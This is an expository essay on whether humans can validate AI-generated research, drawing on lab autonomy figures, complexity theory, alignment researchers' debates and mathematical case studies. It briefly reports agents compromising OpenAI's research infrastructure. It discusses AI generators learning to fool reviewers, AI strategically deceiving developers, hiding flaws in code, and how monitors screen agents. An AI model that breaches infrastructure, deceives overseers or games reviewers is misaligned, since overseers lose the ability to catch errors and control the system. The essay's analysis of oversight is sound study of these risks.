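# Humans as validators of AI reasoning: whether people can check breakthroughs they did not produce

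## The claim, and what a validator has to do

AI systems now write software, run experiments and produce mathematical proofs, and somebody has to decide which of their results to believe. The validator model is the common claim that AI systems can safely work with less and less human help as long as a person checks each result and then sets a harder task. The generator is the AI system, or a person working with one, that produces the result. The validator is the person who decides whether to accept it and what to attempt next.

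The picture is easy to believe when the validator could have done the same work with more time. It is much harder to believe for a breakthrough, where the result is new to everyone and the validator may not be able to follow the reasoning behind it. In that case, whether a human check still controls anything depends on what the checking involves.

### Who holds the view, and why it appeals

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a 2025 keynote at AI Startup School in San Francisco, Andrej Karpathy said of AI models that "they are doing the generation and we as humans are doing the verification." Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, was talking about programming. He described an "autonomy slider" in coding tools such as Cursor, an editor built around AI models. At the lowest setting, the model finishes the line the programmer is typing. At higher settings it rewrites a selected passage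 or a whole file, and at the highest it can change anything in the project. The programmer chooses the setting to suit the difficulty of the task.

Karpathy treated the person as the bottleneck. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself) can produce a thousand lines of code in an instant, but he still has to check that they do the right thing and open no security holes. So he recommended interfaces that display changes visually, because people take in a picture faster than text, and he kept the AI "on the leash" by asking for small pieces of work with precise instructions. He also expected people to give AI more autonomy over the following decade, but he gave no argument that a person stays in control once the pieces of work are too large or too strange to read. His advice suits a programmer reading code in manageable amounts, and applying it to scientific discovery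 needs a separate argument.

The laboratories that build the most capable systems describe their own research in similar terms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI says that, for now, people still choose what to study, pick out the ideas and findings worth following up, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on an Anthropic paper that includes a scenario in which AI does most of the development work while humans set the direction of research.

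Having people validate AI results is attractive partly because expert time is scarce. If a result that takes three working days to produce takes three hours to check, one expert can handle eight times as many results by checking them. (These numbers are only illustrative, and checking may not be that much faster.) The arrangement also keeps a person answerable. Journals, hospitals and courts already hold whoever signs responsible, so a human validator's signature fits into those institutions without new law. The validator can also reject a result before anyone builds on it.

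OpenAI's response to a security breach is a test of that last advantage, the power to stop the work. In July 2026, after the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used to run training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People had kept the power to stop and used it, but they were responding to the breach, not rejecting a research result they had read. A validator who sees only finished results may never see a problem that should stop the work.

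### The loop, and the two jobs inside it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to a training procedure makes a model better at arithmetic. The researcher gives the task to an agent, which returns code, numerical results and a written conclusion. The researcher checks these, perhaps by rerunning the experiment or looking for test questions that leaked into the training data, and then either sends the work back with an objection or accepts it and moves on to a new task, such as testing the same change on a model ten times the size.

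When a validator rejects a piece of reasoning, the objection gives the generator information about what the validator notices. The revised version may fix the error, or it may remove only the symptom the validator noticed, which would make the error harder to catch on the next check.

The validator in this loop does two jobs, control and direction. Control means preventing wrong or dangerous results from being accepted, and stopping the work if necessary. Direction means deciding what to work on. Different people often do these jobs. A journal referee can block a paper but has no say in what its authors study next, while a foundation that funds mathematics chooses the subjects but usually cannot tell whether a given proof is right. In the validator model, one person does both jobs and they are treated as a single safeguard, though a validator might lose one and keep the other.

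Direction is also what the laboratories expect to automate last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes AI systems progressing from carrying out a specified task, to pursuing a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Once a system reaches the last stage, a person no longer directs it in any strong sense and has only control left.

### Understanding, certifying, trusting

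People say that they have "checked" a result when they mean quite different things.

Sometimes the validator understands why the result is right. A mathematician who has worked through a proof can say which step matters most, what would fail if an assumption changed, and where else the method might work.

A validator can sometimes certify that a result is right without understanding it, just as someone can find out that a key fits a lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it. Certification can be extremely reliable, and for very long arguments it may be more reliable than understanding, because a mechanical test doesn't get tired as a reader does. One example is the machine-checked proof, announced in November 2026, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

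Sometimes the validator accepts the result on trust, because the generator has usually been right or because the write-up looks competent. This can be reasonable, and it is how most people accept most of science. But the result is then only as reliable as the generator, and the trust may rest on little evidence. In 2013, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a self-driving car for half an hour without a single intervention, and thought the technology was about to arrive. Twelve years later, he pointed out that driverless cars still relied on a good deal of remote human help.

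The two jobs require different grades. Certification may be enough for control, provided that the thing certified is what people wanted. Direction requires more, because someone who knows that a theorem is true but not why will struggle to say which questions it has brought within reach. A validator could therefore have excellent control over each result and still have little basis for choosing what to pursue next.

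In practice, a validator may also slip from one grade to another without deciding to. They may begin by understanding, move to spot checks when the work piles up, and end by trusting. Psychologists call one part of this drift automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### What an approval is worth

A little arithmetic makes the stakes clearer. Let *e* be the generator's error rate, the share of its results that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong results that the validator rejects. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct results that the validator rejects by mistake. The residual error is the share of approved results that are nevertheless wrong:

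residual error = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction counts the wrong results that get through. The bottom counts everything that gets through, wrong or right.

Suppose a generator is wrong one time in five (e = 0.2), and a good validator catches 80% of the errors (c = 0.8) but wrongly rejects 10% of the correct work (f = 0.1). Out of 100 results, 20 are wrong, and the validator catches 16 of them. Of the 80 correct results, it approves 72. So 4 of the 76 approved results are wrong, a residual error of about 5%. The check cuts the error rate to roughly a quarter of what it was, but it also discards 8 correct results.

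Now suppose the validator doesn't understand the work well enough to judge it. They still reject one result in ten, but they are equally likely to reject correct and wrong results (c = f = 0.1). Then 18 wrong results and 72 correct ones pass, and the residual error is 18 out of 90, or 20%, the same as the generator's original error rate. Approval therefore gives no information about whether a result is correct, though an observer who counted rejections might think the process strict.

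This holds whenever c = f, because the formula then reduces to e. An approval is evidence of correctness only if the validator rejects wrong work more often than right work. A validator who finds fluent mistakes persuasive and unfamiliar truths suspicious might have c = 0.1 and f = 0.4, in which case about 27% of the approved results are wrong, and the check is worse than none. That combination would be odd for routine work, but it is a real concern for breakthroughs, because correct new work tends to look strange.

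A generator that errs 5% of the time, paired with a useless validator, yields 5% residual error, almost exactly what the good validator achieved with the weaker generator. Nobody could tell these two arrangements apart from the approved results alone. The difference appears when the work gets harder. If the generator's error rate rises to 40%, the useless validator leaves the residual error at 40%, while the good one, still at c = 0.8 and f = 0.1, holds it to about 13%. But harder work probably lowers the catch rate too, and if c drops to 0.4, the residual error is about 31%. The validator model requires harder tasks at every turn of the loop, so it probably raises the generator's error rate and lowers the validator's catch rate at the same time.

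Errors can also accumulate as later work builds on accepted results, so even a modest error rate per approval can make a research programme unreliable. If ten steps each depend on the one before, and each has a 5% chance of containing an error that validation missed, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At 20%, it is about 11%. This calculation is crude because it treats the errors as independent and ignores the fact that later work often exposes earlier mistakes.

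The formula requires the catch rate, c, which no one can work out from the approved results alone. Estimating it takes a set of results whose errors are known in some other way.

### How far autonomy has moved

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

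The ratio limits how much checking people can do. If OpenAI's researchers did nothing all day but check, they could spend about two hours and 35 minutes on each eight hours of agent running time. That may be plenty, since much of the running time is presumably waiting or failed attempts, but the time available for each agent hour shrinks as the ratio grows.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that people do more than check finished results. Over the latest six months for which the company had data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So the human usually helped to produce the result as well as judge it, and presumably learned something about it along the way. If interventions become rarer, validators will see less of how a result came about. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that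 the agents produced, which suggests that setting direction is the part of the work that has shifted least from humans to AI. This is weak evidence, though, because a one-paragraph plan can steer a month of work.

Anthropic measures the shift differently. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company borrowed a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

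In August, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above and 26% at AL4, up from less than 1% at AL4 in February. None of the areas it measured reached AL5. In this report's terms, moving from AL3 to AL4 roughly means going from working alongside the AI to validating what it did, and AL5 would remove the validator.

"Supervises" can mean many things. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it ran. A separate system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These reviews look for misbehaviour and do not judge research results, so we can learn little from them about how carefully people examine the results.

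Both companies are reporting on themselves. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks for Anthropic's index. Any mistakes Claude made about who led a task would therefore carry over into the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

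Outside scrutiny has been incomplete. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, draws on much deeper access. However, it assesses how far AI speeds up the company's research, not the 26% figure, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures such as its index.

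The numbers that companies have published so far mostly describe the generator: how long it runs, how often it succeeds, and how much of the work it leads. None of them is a catch rate, the share of errors a validator finds. Anthropic does report that its monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000 during August, but without knowing how many decisions should have been blocked, nobody can tell whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics meant to track, among other things, whether human oversight can keep pace as AI research speeds up.

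## Whether checking is easier than producing

Because the laboratories have not published a catch rate, the case for the validator model depends largely on a general belief that checking a result takes less time and skill than producing it. Everyday experience supports this belief, since most people can tell a good meal from a bad one even if they cannot cook. The best evidence for it comes from mathematics, where it can be stated exactly.

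### What complexity theory offers

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check: finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers when given only their product. Nobody knows a practical way to do this, and internet security depends on that. But anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second by multiplying the two numbers and comparing the result with the given product. This catches every wrong pair, so it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a genius or from a machine that is wrong 99 times in 100.

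The two primes act as a certificate, extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Computer scientists use this idea to define NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means roughly that doubling the length of the question multiplies the checking time by no more than some fixed factor. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most computer scientists believe they do. If they are right, some questions have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

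NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP doesn't imply that checking is easier than solving in general. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), gives a counterexample to the general claim. Writing a computer program that eventually stops takes a few seconds, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. Someone who must check whatever program they are given may therefore have a much harder job than the person who wrote it.

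Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that if it isn't obvious that the program stops, the checker can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This is a good reply, and it describes how sensible people delegate work. With breakthroughs, though, a validator who sends back everything obscure will catch more errors but will also send back correct results that nobody yet knows how to simplify.

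### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

A certificate is a fixed document. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can do far more by asking questions.

A colour-blind man can test his friend's claim that two balls, which look identical to him, are red and green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or not on the toss of a coin, and shows them again. His friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend would have to guess and would be right only half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so if the friend is right every time, the man can be nearly certain that the balls differ, even though he still cannot see the difference.

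Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the general version, the interactive proof, in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a checker that has little computing power, doesn't trust the prover, and can toss coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true statement, and a dishonest prover must have only a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

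One such exchange, the sum-check protocol, shows how much this can achieve. Say the prover claims to know the total of a formula with 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, added up over every combination. There are about 10^30 combinations, so the checker could never do the sum. Instead it goes through these steps:

1. The checker asks the prover for the sum written as a function of the first variable alone, with the other 99 already added up. For a suitable formula this is a short polynomial.
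2. It confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. It picks a random number, substitutes it for the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the smaller sum that results.
4. The two repeat this for every variable. At the end there is nothing left to add, and the checker works out the formula once, by itself, at the random numbers it chose.

A prover who lied about the total has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the false and true polynomials almost certainly differ at the checker's random number. The prover then has another false claim to defend, and this repeats each round until the last claim, which the checker can test alone.

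Adi Shamir used this technique to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists think this class is much larger than NP. It includes, for instance, deciding which player wins from a given position in the board game Hex with perfect play, on a board of any size.

This is the best theoretical reason to think that a weak validator could control a much stronger generator, and it helped inspire proposals in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge. But the protocol requires an exact formula, a checker that makes no arithmetic errors, and a prover that has completed the enormous computation. The checker tests the prover's claims by substituting random numbers into the formula, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for an argument about whether a drug trial was well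 designed.

### Where the asymmetry fails

Checking is reliably easier than producing only when the question is precise enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, there is a certificate or series of questions short enough to get through, and the validator can carry out the check. Otherwise, checking can take as much work as producing, or more.

A claim that something is absent, such as a security flaw in a large program, can be hard to check. Someone who says there is a flaw can supply the input that triggers it, and anyone can run the program and watch. The claim that there is no flaw covers every possible input, and a program that reads a message of just 100 bytes has about 10^241 of those. Some claims of absence are easier to check. A prime number has no divisors apart from 1 and itself, and mathematicians have found short certificates that prove a number is prime. But they first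 had to discover the facts about prime numbers that these certificates rely on, and nobody has comparable facts about arbitrary software.

A long argument may have no short certificate. To show that the first player can force a win from some position in a complicated board game, an argument has to cover everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has ten possible replies at each of 20 turns, that is 10^20 lines of play. A clever pattern sometimes shortens the argument, but there is no reason to expect one every time. Some research arguments are similar on a smaller scale. They go through many special cases, and the conclusion doesn't show which case contains a mistake, so the validator has to check them all. A validator who understands the question and every individual step can still run out of time.

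More time does not help when the criterion for success is unclear or disputed. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives the example of buying a fridge. He can't write a test that only the best fridge by his own long-term values would pass, because he doesn't know those values well enough. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about what he wants were right. Two people sharing a kitchen could also agree on the price, noise and number of shelves and still disagree about which fridge to buy. One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that the fridge problem isn't hard in the sense of complexity theory, which concerns precisely stated questions.

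### The dispute among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether such failures are exceptions or the norm. The question matters to them because some hope to have AI do much of their field's research while people evaluate the work.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post about OpenAI's strategy at the time, Leike (2022) argues that, as a very general principle, evaluation is easier than generation. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His best example is academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviewers spending three hours each take 12. Yet separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, and on accepting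 the top-rated ones 94% of the time.

If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree about 62% of the time, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The agreement above chance still reflects real information, obtained with about a hundredth of the effort of producing the papers, which is what Leike wanted to show. But two committees can also both accept a paper with a mistake that neither noticed, so their agreement doesn't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes.

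Leike lists exceptions to his claim that checking is easier than producing. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without laboratory equipment, so the market fills up with poor products. He also warns that a malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code where a reviewer wouldn't think to look. If running the suspect code is too risky, he adds, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than checking it.

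Christiano (2022) states the principle more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", and offers this as practical experience, without much argument. His most persuasive example, from his exchange with Wentworth, is the program with a possible security flaw. Finding the flaw may take weeks, but confirming it is usually quick once a person or an AI points it out. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for writing malicious code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks soon after someone explained them. Leike uses the same idea in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

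This is a strong point about individual flaws, but it doesn't establish that the program has none left. A validator who has confirmed ten still has to judge whether there are more.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that a buyer who cannot judge quality cannot reliably buy it. He recalls a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent, and the expert can't make the client see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks the real situation is worse, because a client that ignorant is quite likely to hire somebody equally ignorant, or a competent person who is happy to hide the problems. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who observed that a company can't make beautiful products just by hiring a great designer, because managers without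 taste can't tell which designers are great. Trying again doesn't help, because the buyer doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong and so has no failure to learn from.

He finds the same thing at home. If he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would expect to find flaws he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

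One reply is that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. One of Wentworth's critics said that he didn't care about unnoticed flaws in a fridge unless it would be easier to build a better fridge than to notice them. A reviewer of the 2023 essay argued that if understanding ideas were no easier than inventing them, people with correct solutions could never convince anyone else, yet some plainly do.

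Both replies are right about how hard checking is compared with producing, but Wentworth's main worry concerns dangerous systems, where delegation fails if there is a single property that people need and cannot check. His leading example is whether an AI is strategically deceiving its developers. His critics answer that deception can take many forms, that testers will catch some of them, and that each case they catch is evidence about how often the training process produces the others. How reassuring that is depends on how many undetected cases people can tolerate.

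Another difficulty arises when the generator learns from the validator's approval. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that training an AI to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that, among all possible ten-page proposals that look good to a reviewer, only a small fraction are good. Christiano answered that the same argument would apply equally to proposals written by people, and that it does not account for the reviewer's skill. Wentworth responded that people can trust the process by which they reached an idea, as well as the finished text.

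The good validator in the earlier example left a residual error of about 5% when one result in five was wrong. By the residual-error formula, if 99 of every 100 drafts are wrong, the same validator leaves an error of about 96%, even if the generator keeps trying until a draft passes. To bring the error back to 5%, the validator would have to catch about 99.95% of the wrong drafts. Christiano is right that the reviewer's skill matters, but the skill required depends on how many plausible wrong answers the generator can produce, and a breakthrough problem probably has a great many.

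The evidence favors Leike and Christiano on whether checking takes less effort than producing, and that is enough to justify using AI for work where a missed mistake only wastes time. But human validation is also supposed to keep AI safe as it becomes more autonomous. Whether it can depends on which errors people miss, and Wentworth's objections on that point are harder to answer.

### Why AI improves fastest where checking is cheap

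Wei (2025), an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts towards whatever scored well. Training therefore works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a computer can score each attempt within seconds and many at once, and the scores closely track quality and rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

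His example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure the result, so nobody has to understand how the system found an arrangement.

Wei calls his claim a law and says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but he doesn't measure either quantity. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, and as he notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would have been unlikely to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks but provides much less evidence about other tasks, though the mechanism is still convincing.

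People who validate AI reasoning will see AI succeed repeatedly in areas where its work is easy to check. They may then trust it too readily in areas where checking is hard, even though the checks are part of the reason it succeeded. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some reason for optimism: evaluation is a problem in many other fields too, so there will be commercial reasons to solve it. But the essay also warns that the stakes in those fields may be lower and that the solution may come too late.

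Wei points out that people can make checking easier by spending effort in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets anyone check a program without reading it. This partly answers Wentworth, because a buyer who knows little can use tests written by an expert. But somebody still has to think of the right tests. Wei says a layperson can quickly see whether a site like Instagram works properly. They can see whether photographs load, but they would be unlikely to notice that strangers could access the private ones.

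### Which tasks admit which check

The kind of check a task allows makes more difference than how hard the task was to do.

| Kind of check | What the validator does | Tasks that suit it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Follows the reasoning and looks for mistakes | Arguments and code short enough to follow closely | A plausible false step, or a mistake deep in a long text |
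| Formal proof | Has software test every step against fixed rules | Theorems, and programs with an exact specification | A formal statement that differs from what people meant |
| Experiment | Tries the result out and measures what happens | Programs with tests, engineering designs, predictions | Effects too rare, slow or dangerous to test for |
| Judgement | Weighs the result against standards nobody can fully state | Choice of research problem, quality of an explanation | Work that appeals to the judge without being good |

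The effort involved varies a good deal within each row. Reading is quick when a claim cites a source the reader can look up, and much slower when it rests on the writer's own reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for AI systems. People can check the systems' documented claims, but the habits of reasoning behind those claims have no source to consult. Writing an essay can take less time than checking every statement in it. Experiments range from running a program for a second to testing Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test.

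Some results need several kinds of check. If an AI designs a drug, chemists can read the proposed method of making it, a trial can measure what it does to patients, and somebody then has to judge whether the benefit is worth the side effects, which they can get wrong even if the trial was good.

People can sometimes move a task from one row to another by working out exactly what they want. A programmer who writes a full specification can have a proof assistant such as Lean check a program that would otherwise need a careful reader. Wentworth objects that writing the specification usually takes at least as much work as writing the program, and he is often right about ordinary software. The approach suits theorems much better, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof that runs to hundreds of pages.

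## Experts reading an argument they did not write

Of the four kinds of check, reading is the most likely to leave a validator understanding why a result is true. It also depends most on who does it. The clearest record of how well it works comes from mathematics.

### How a mathematician reads a proof

Much of a research paper is routine, so an experienced referee usually looks for the one or two steps the result most depends on. The referee tests those hardest, often by working through a small example.

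The referee also compares the argument with what mathematicians already know. A sound new method should reproduce the old results in the cases they cover. If a method for proving a conjecture would also prove a similar statement known to be false, it contains a mistake, even if the referee can't find it.

Proofs also tend to go wrong in familiar ways. An author may quote a theorem without checking one of its conditions, or treat an estimate that holds for each case separately as if it held for all of them at once. Small errors matter too. According to The Indian Express, a sign error in one of the 722 AI-generated manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 invalidated two others that relied on it.

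Readers also rely on the author's record, and a referee will usually take more of the routine steps on trust if the author has proved hard theorems in the same field. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, also speaks of a "metaphorical mathematical smell", according to The Decoder, meaning an expert's sense that something is wrong before they can say what.

### Where reading fell short before AI

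In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a series of lectures at Cambridge, and the audience applauded. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which Wiles needed another year to repair. The flaw emerged only when somebody went through the details. Andrew Granville, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, suspects that some well-known and heavily scrutinised proofs still have problems.

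The proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to check. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express, drawing on a book by Kevin Hartnett, reports that after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, could not certify the proof as a whole. Hales turned to a formal proof, which by his own account took about 20 work-years and around 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

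Despite their skill and several years of effort, the referees could not rule out an error in so much material. The residual-error formula assumes that a validator either approves or rejects a result, but these referees in effect answered that they couldn't tell. That answer was useful because it led Hales to look for another kind of check. A validator who has to keep up with a fast generator may find it much harder to give that answer.

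Mathematicians already accept some papers that no single validator has understood in full. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part, and he thinks that is fine.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that nothing does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

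On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The company had been testing the model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many *n*, the proof gives an arrangement of *n* points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

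Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, wrote out a simplified proof that they had checked themselves. It starts from Erdős's grid. If each grid point is a complex number a + bi, with *a* and *b* whole numbers, two points are a unit apart when their difference has length 1. Erdős kept this number system and enlarged the grid. The new proof uses a sequence of larger and larger number systems, in which each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one:

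1. Take all the numbers in a suitable lattice whose coordinates are all below a fixed size. There are at most A^f of them, where A is a constant.
2. Find a large collection of numbers whose coordinates all have length exactly 1. Adding one of these to a number well inside the window gives another number in the window.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each number, which turns the window into a set of points in the plane. Every addition in step 2 now gives two points one unit apart, and there are at least ½B^f such pairs.
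4. Let *f* grow. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs keeps outrunning the number of points by a fixed power, and the conjecture is false.

The argument works only if B is larger than A, which requires the collection in step 2 to be large. A counting argument produces that collection but loses a factor that depends on the number system, and this loss could cancel the gain. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 provides number systems in which the loss stays under control as *f* grows. A specialist would therefore know which step to check first.

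Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew this theorem. Litt writes that "it did not take long" to convince himself, and that he spent much of the following weekend on variations. None of the nine authors says how many hours the checking took. One of them, Thomas Bloom, had listed the problem among Erdős's top ten on 16 April, less than five weeks before the announcement.

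The nine found no error, but they found that the model's proof was more complicated than necessary. It used many prime numbers, which had to be balanced carefully against the size of the number system. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, noticed that a high power of a single prime was enough. The simplified proof gives an exponent about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above the conjectured one, which is enough to refute the conjecture, and Sawin has since raised the excess to 0.014. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. The omission affects credit and makes checking harder, because good references let a reader concentrate on the new steps.

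They also learned why people had missed the construction. Sawin showed that the most natural generalisation, which keeps one number system and enlarges the set of points, gives Erdős's original bound whichever system is used, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. He then tried the new method on two neighbouring problems and found serious obstacles in both. He understood the idea well enough to say where it would probably stop working. Asked whether the proof had improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry, Bloom answered "a moderated yes", because the proof revealed a deeper link with number theory but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

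The nine people named did not all check the proof independently. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail and drew on the reactions of colleagues who understood it. He still said that, if asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended it to *Annals* without hesitation. He was judging the result's importance and taking its correctness on trust. Later evidence supports the readers. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line machine-checked version of the proof that takes two earlier theorems as given.

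### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros, and their positions encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann Hypothesis is the conjecture that all of them, apart from the well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line called the critical line. Mathematicians have proved this for a growing share of the zeros. Norman Levinson proved it for at least one third in 1974, and Conrey (1989), in *At least two fifths of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, reached 40%. *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*, by Pratt, Robles and colleagues, later raised the record only slightly, to just over 41.6%.

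In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis itself. A first round of 650 ideas failed. In the second round, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half, and 13 of them checked the others' arguments.

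The result builds on a calculation by Hugh Montgomery from 1973. Some zeros may count more than once, and the number of times a zero counts is its multiplicity, *m*. Let N be the sum of the multiplicities. Assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, Montgomery's method uses the primes to show that the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most about 4N/3. In the sum of 2m − m² over the distinct zeros, a zero that counts once contributes 1, one that counts twice contributes 0, and any other contributes a negative amount. So the number of zeros that count only once is at least this sum, which is at least about 2N − 4N/3, or two thirds of N.

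The method needs the assumption because it discards terms that must be positive when every zero lies on the line, and zeros off the line can make those terms negative. In *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, Goldston and Suriajaya (2025) had shown that two thirds would follow under weaker assumptions, and had identified this as the remaining obstacle.

Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, avoids it by using a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each zero on the line adds a positive piece to the matrix, while each pair of zeros off the line adds a block with one positive and one negative direction. The primes determine the two totals the proof needs. A short inequality then limits how many pairs could be off the line given those totals, and the answer is again 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, this time without assumptions. A better choice of one function in the construction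 raises this to 67.25%.

The paper names four people who read the proof closely. Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians at Anthropic, studied it in detail, rederived the argument independently and accepted responsibility for any remaining errors. The outside readers were Brian Conrey, who had once held the record, and Dan Goldston, who had spent years on the approach that the proof completes. Goldston's own work stood to gain from the result, but few people were better placed to notice if the old obstacle had returned in another form.

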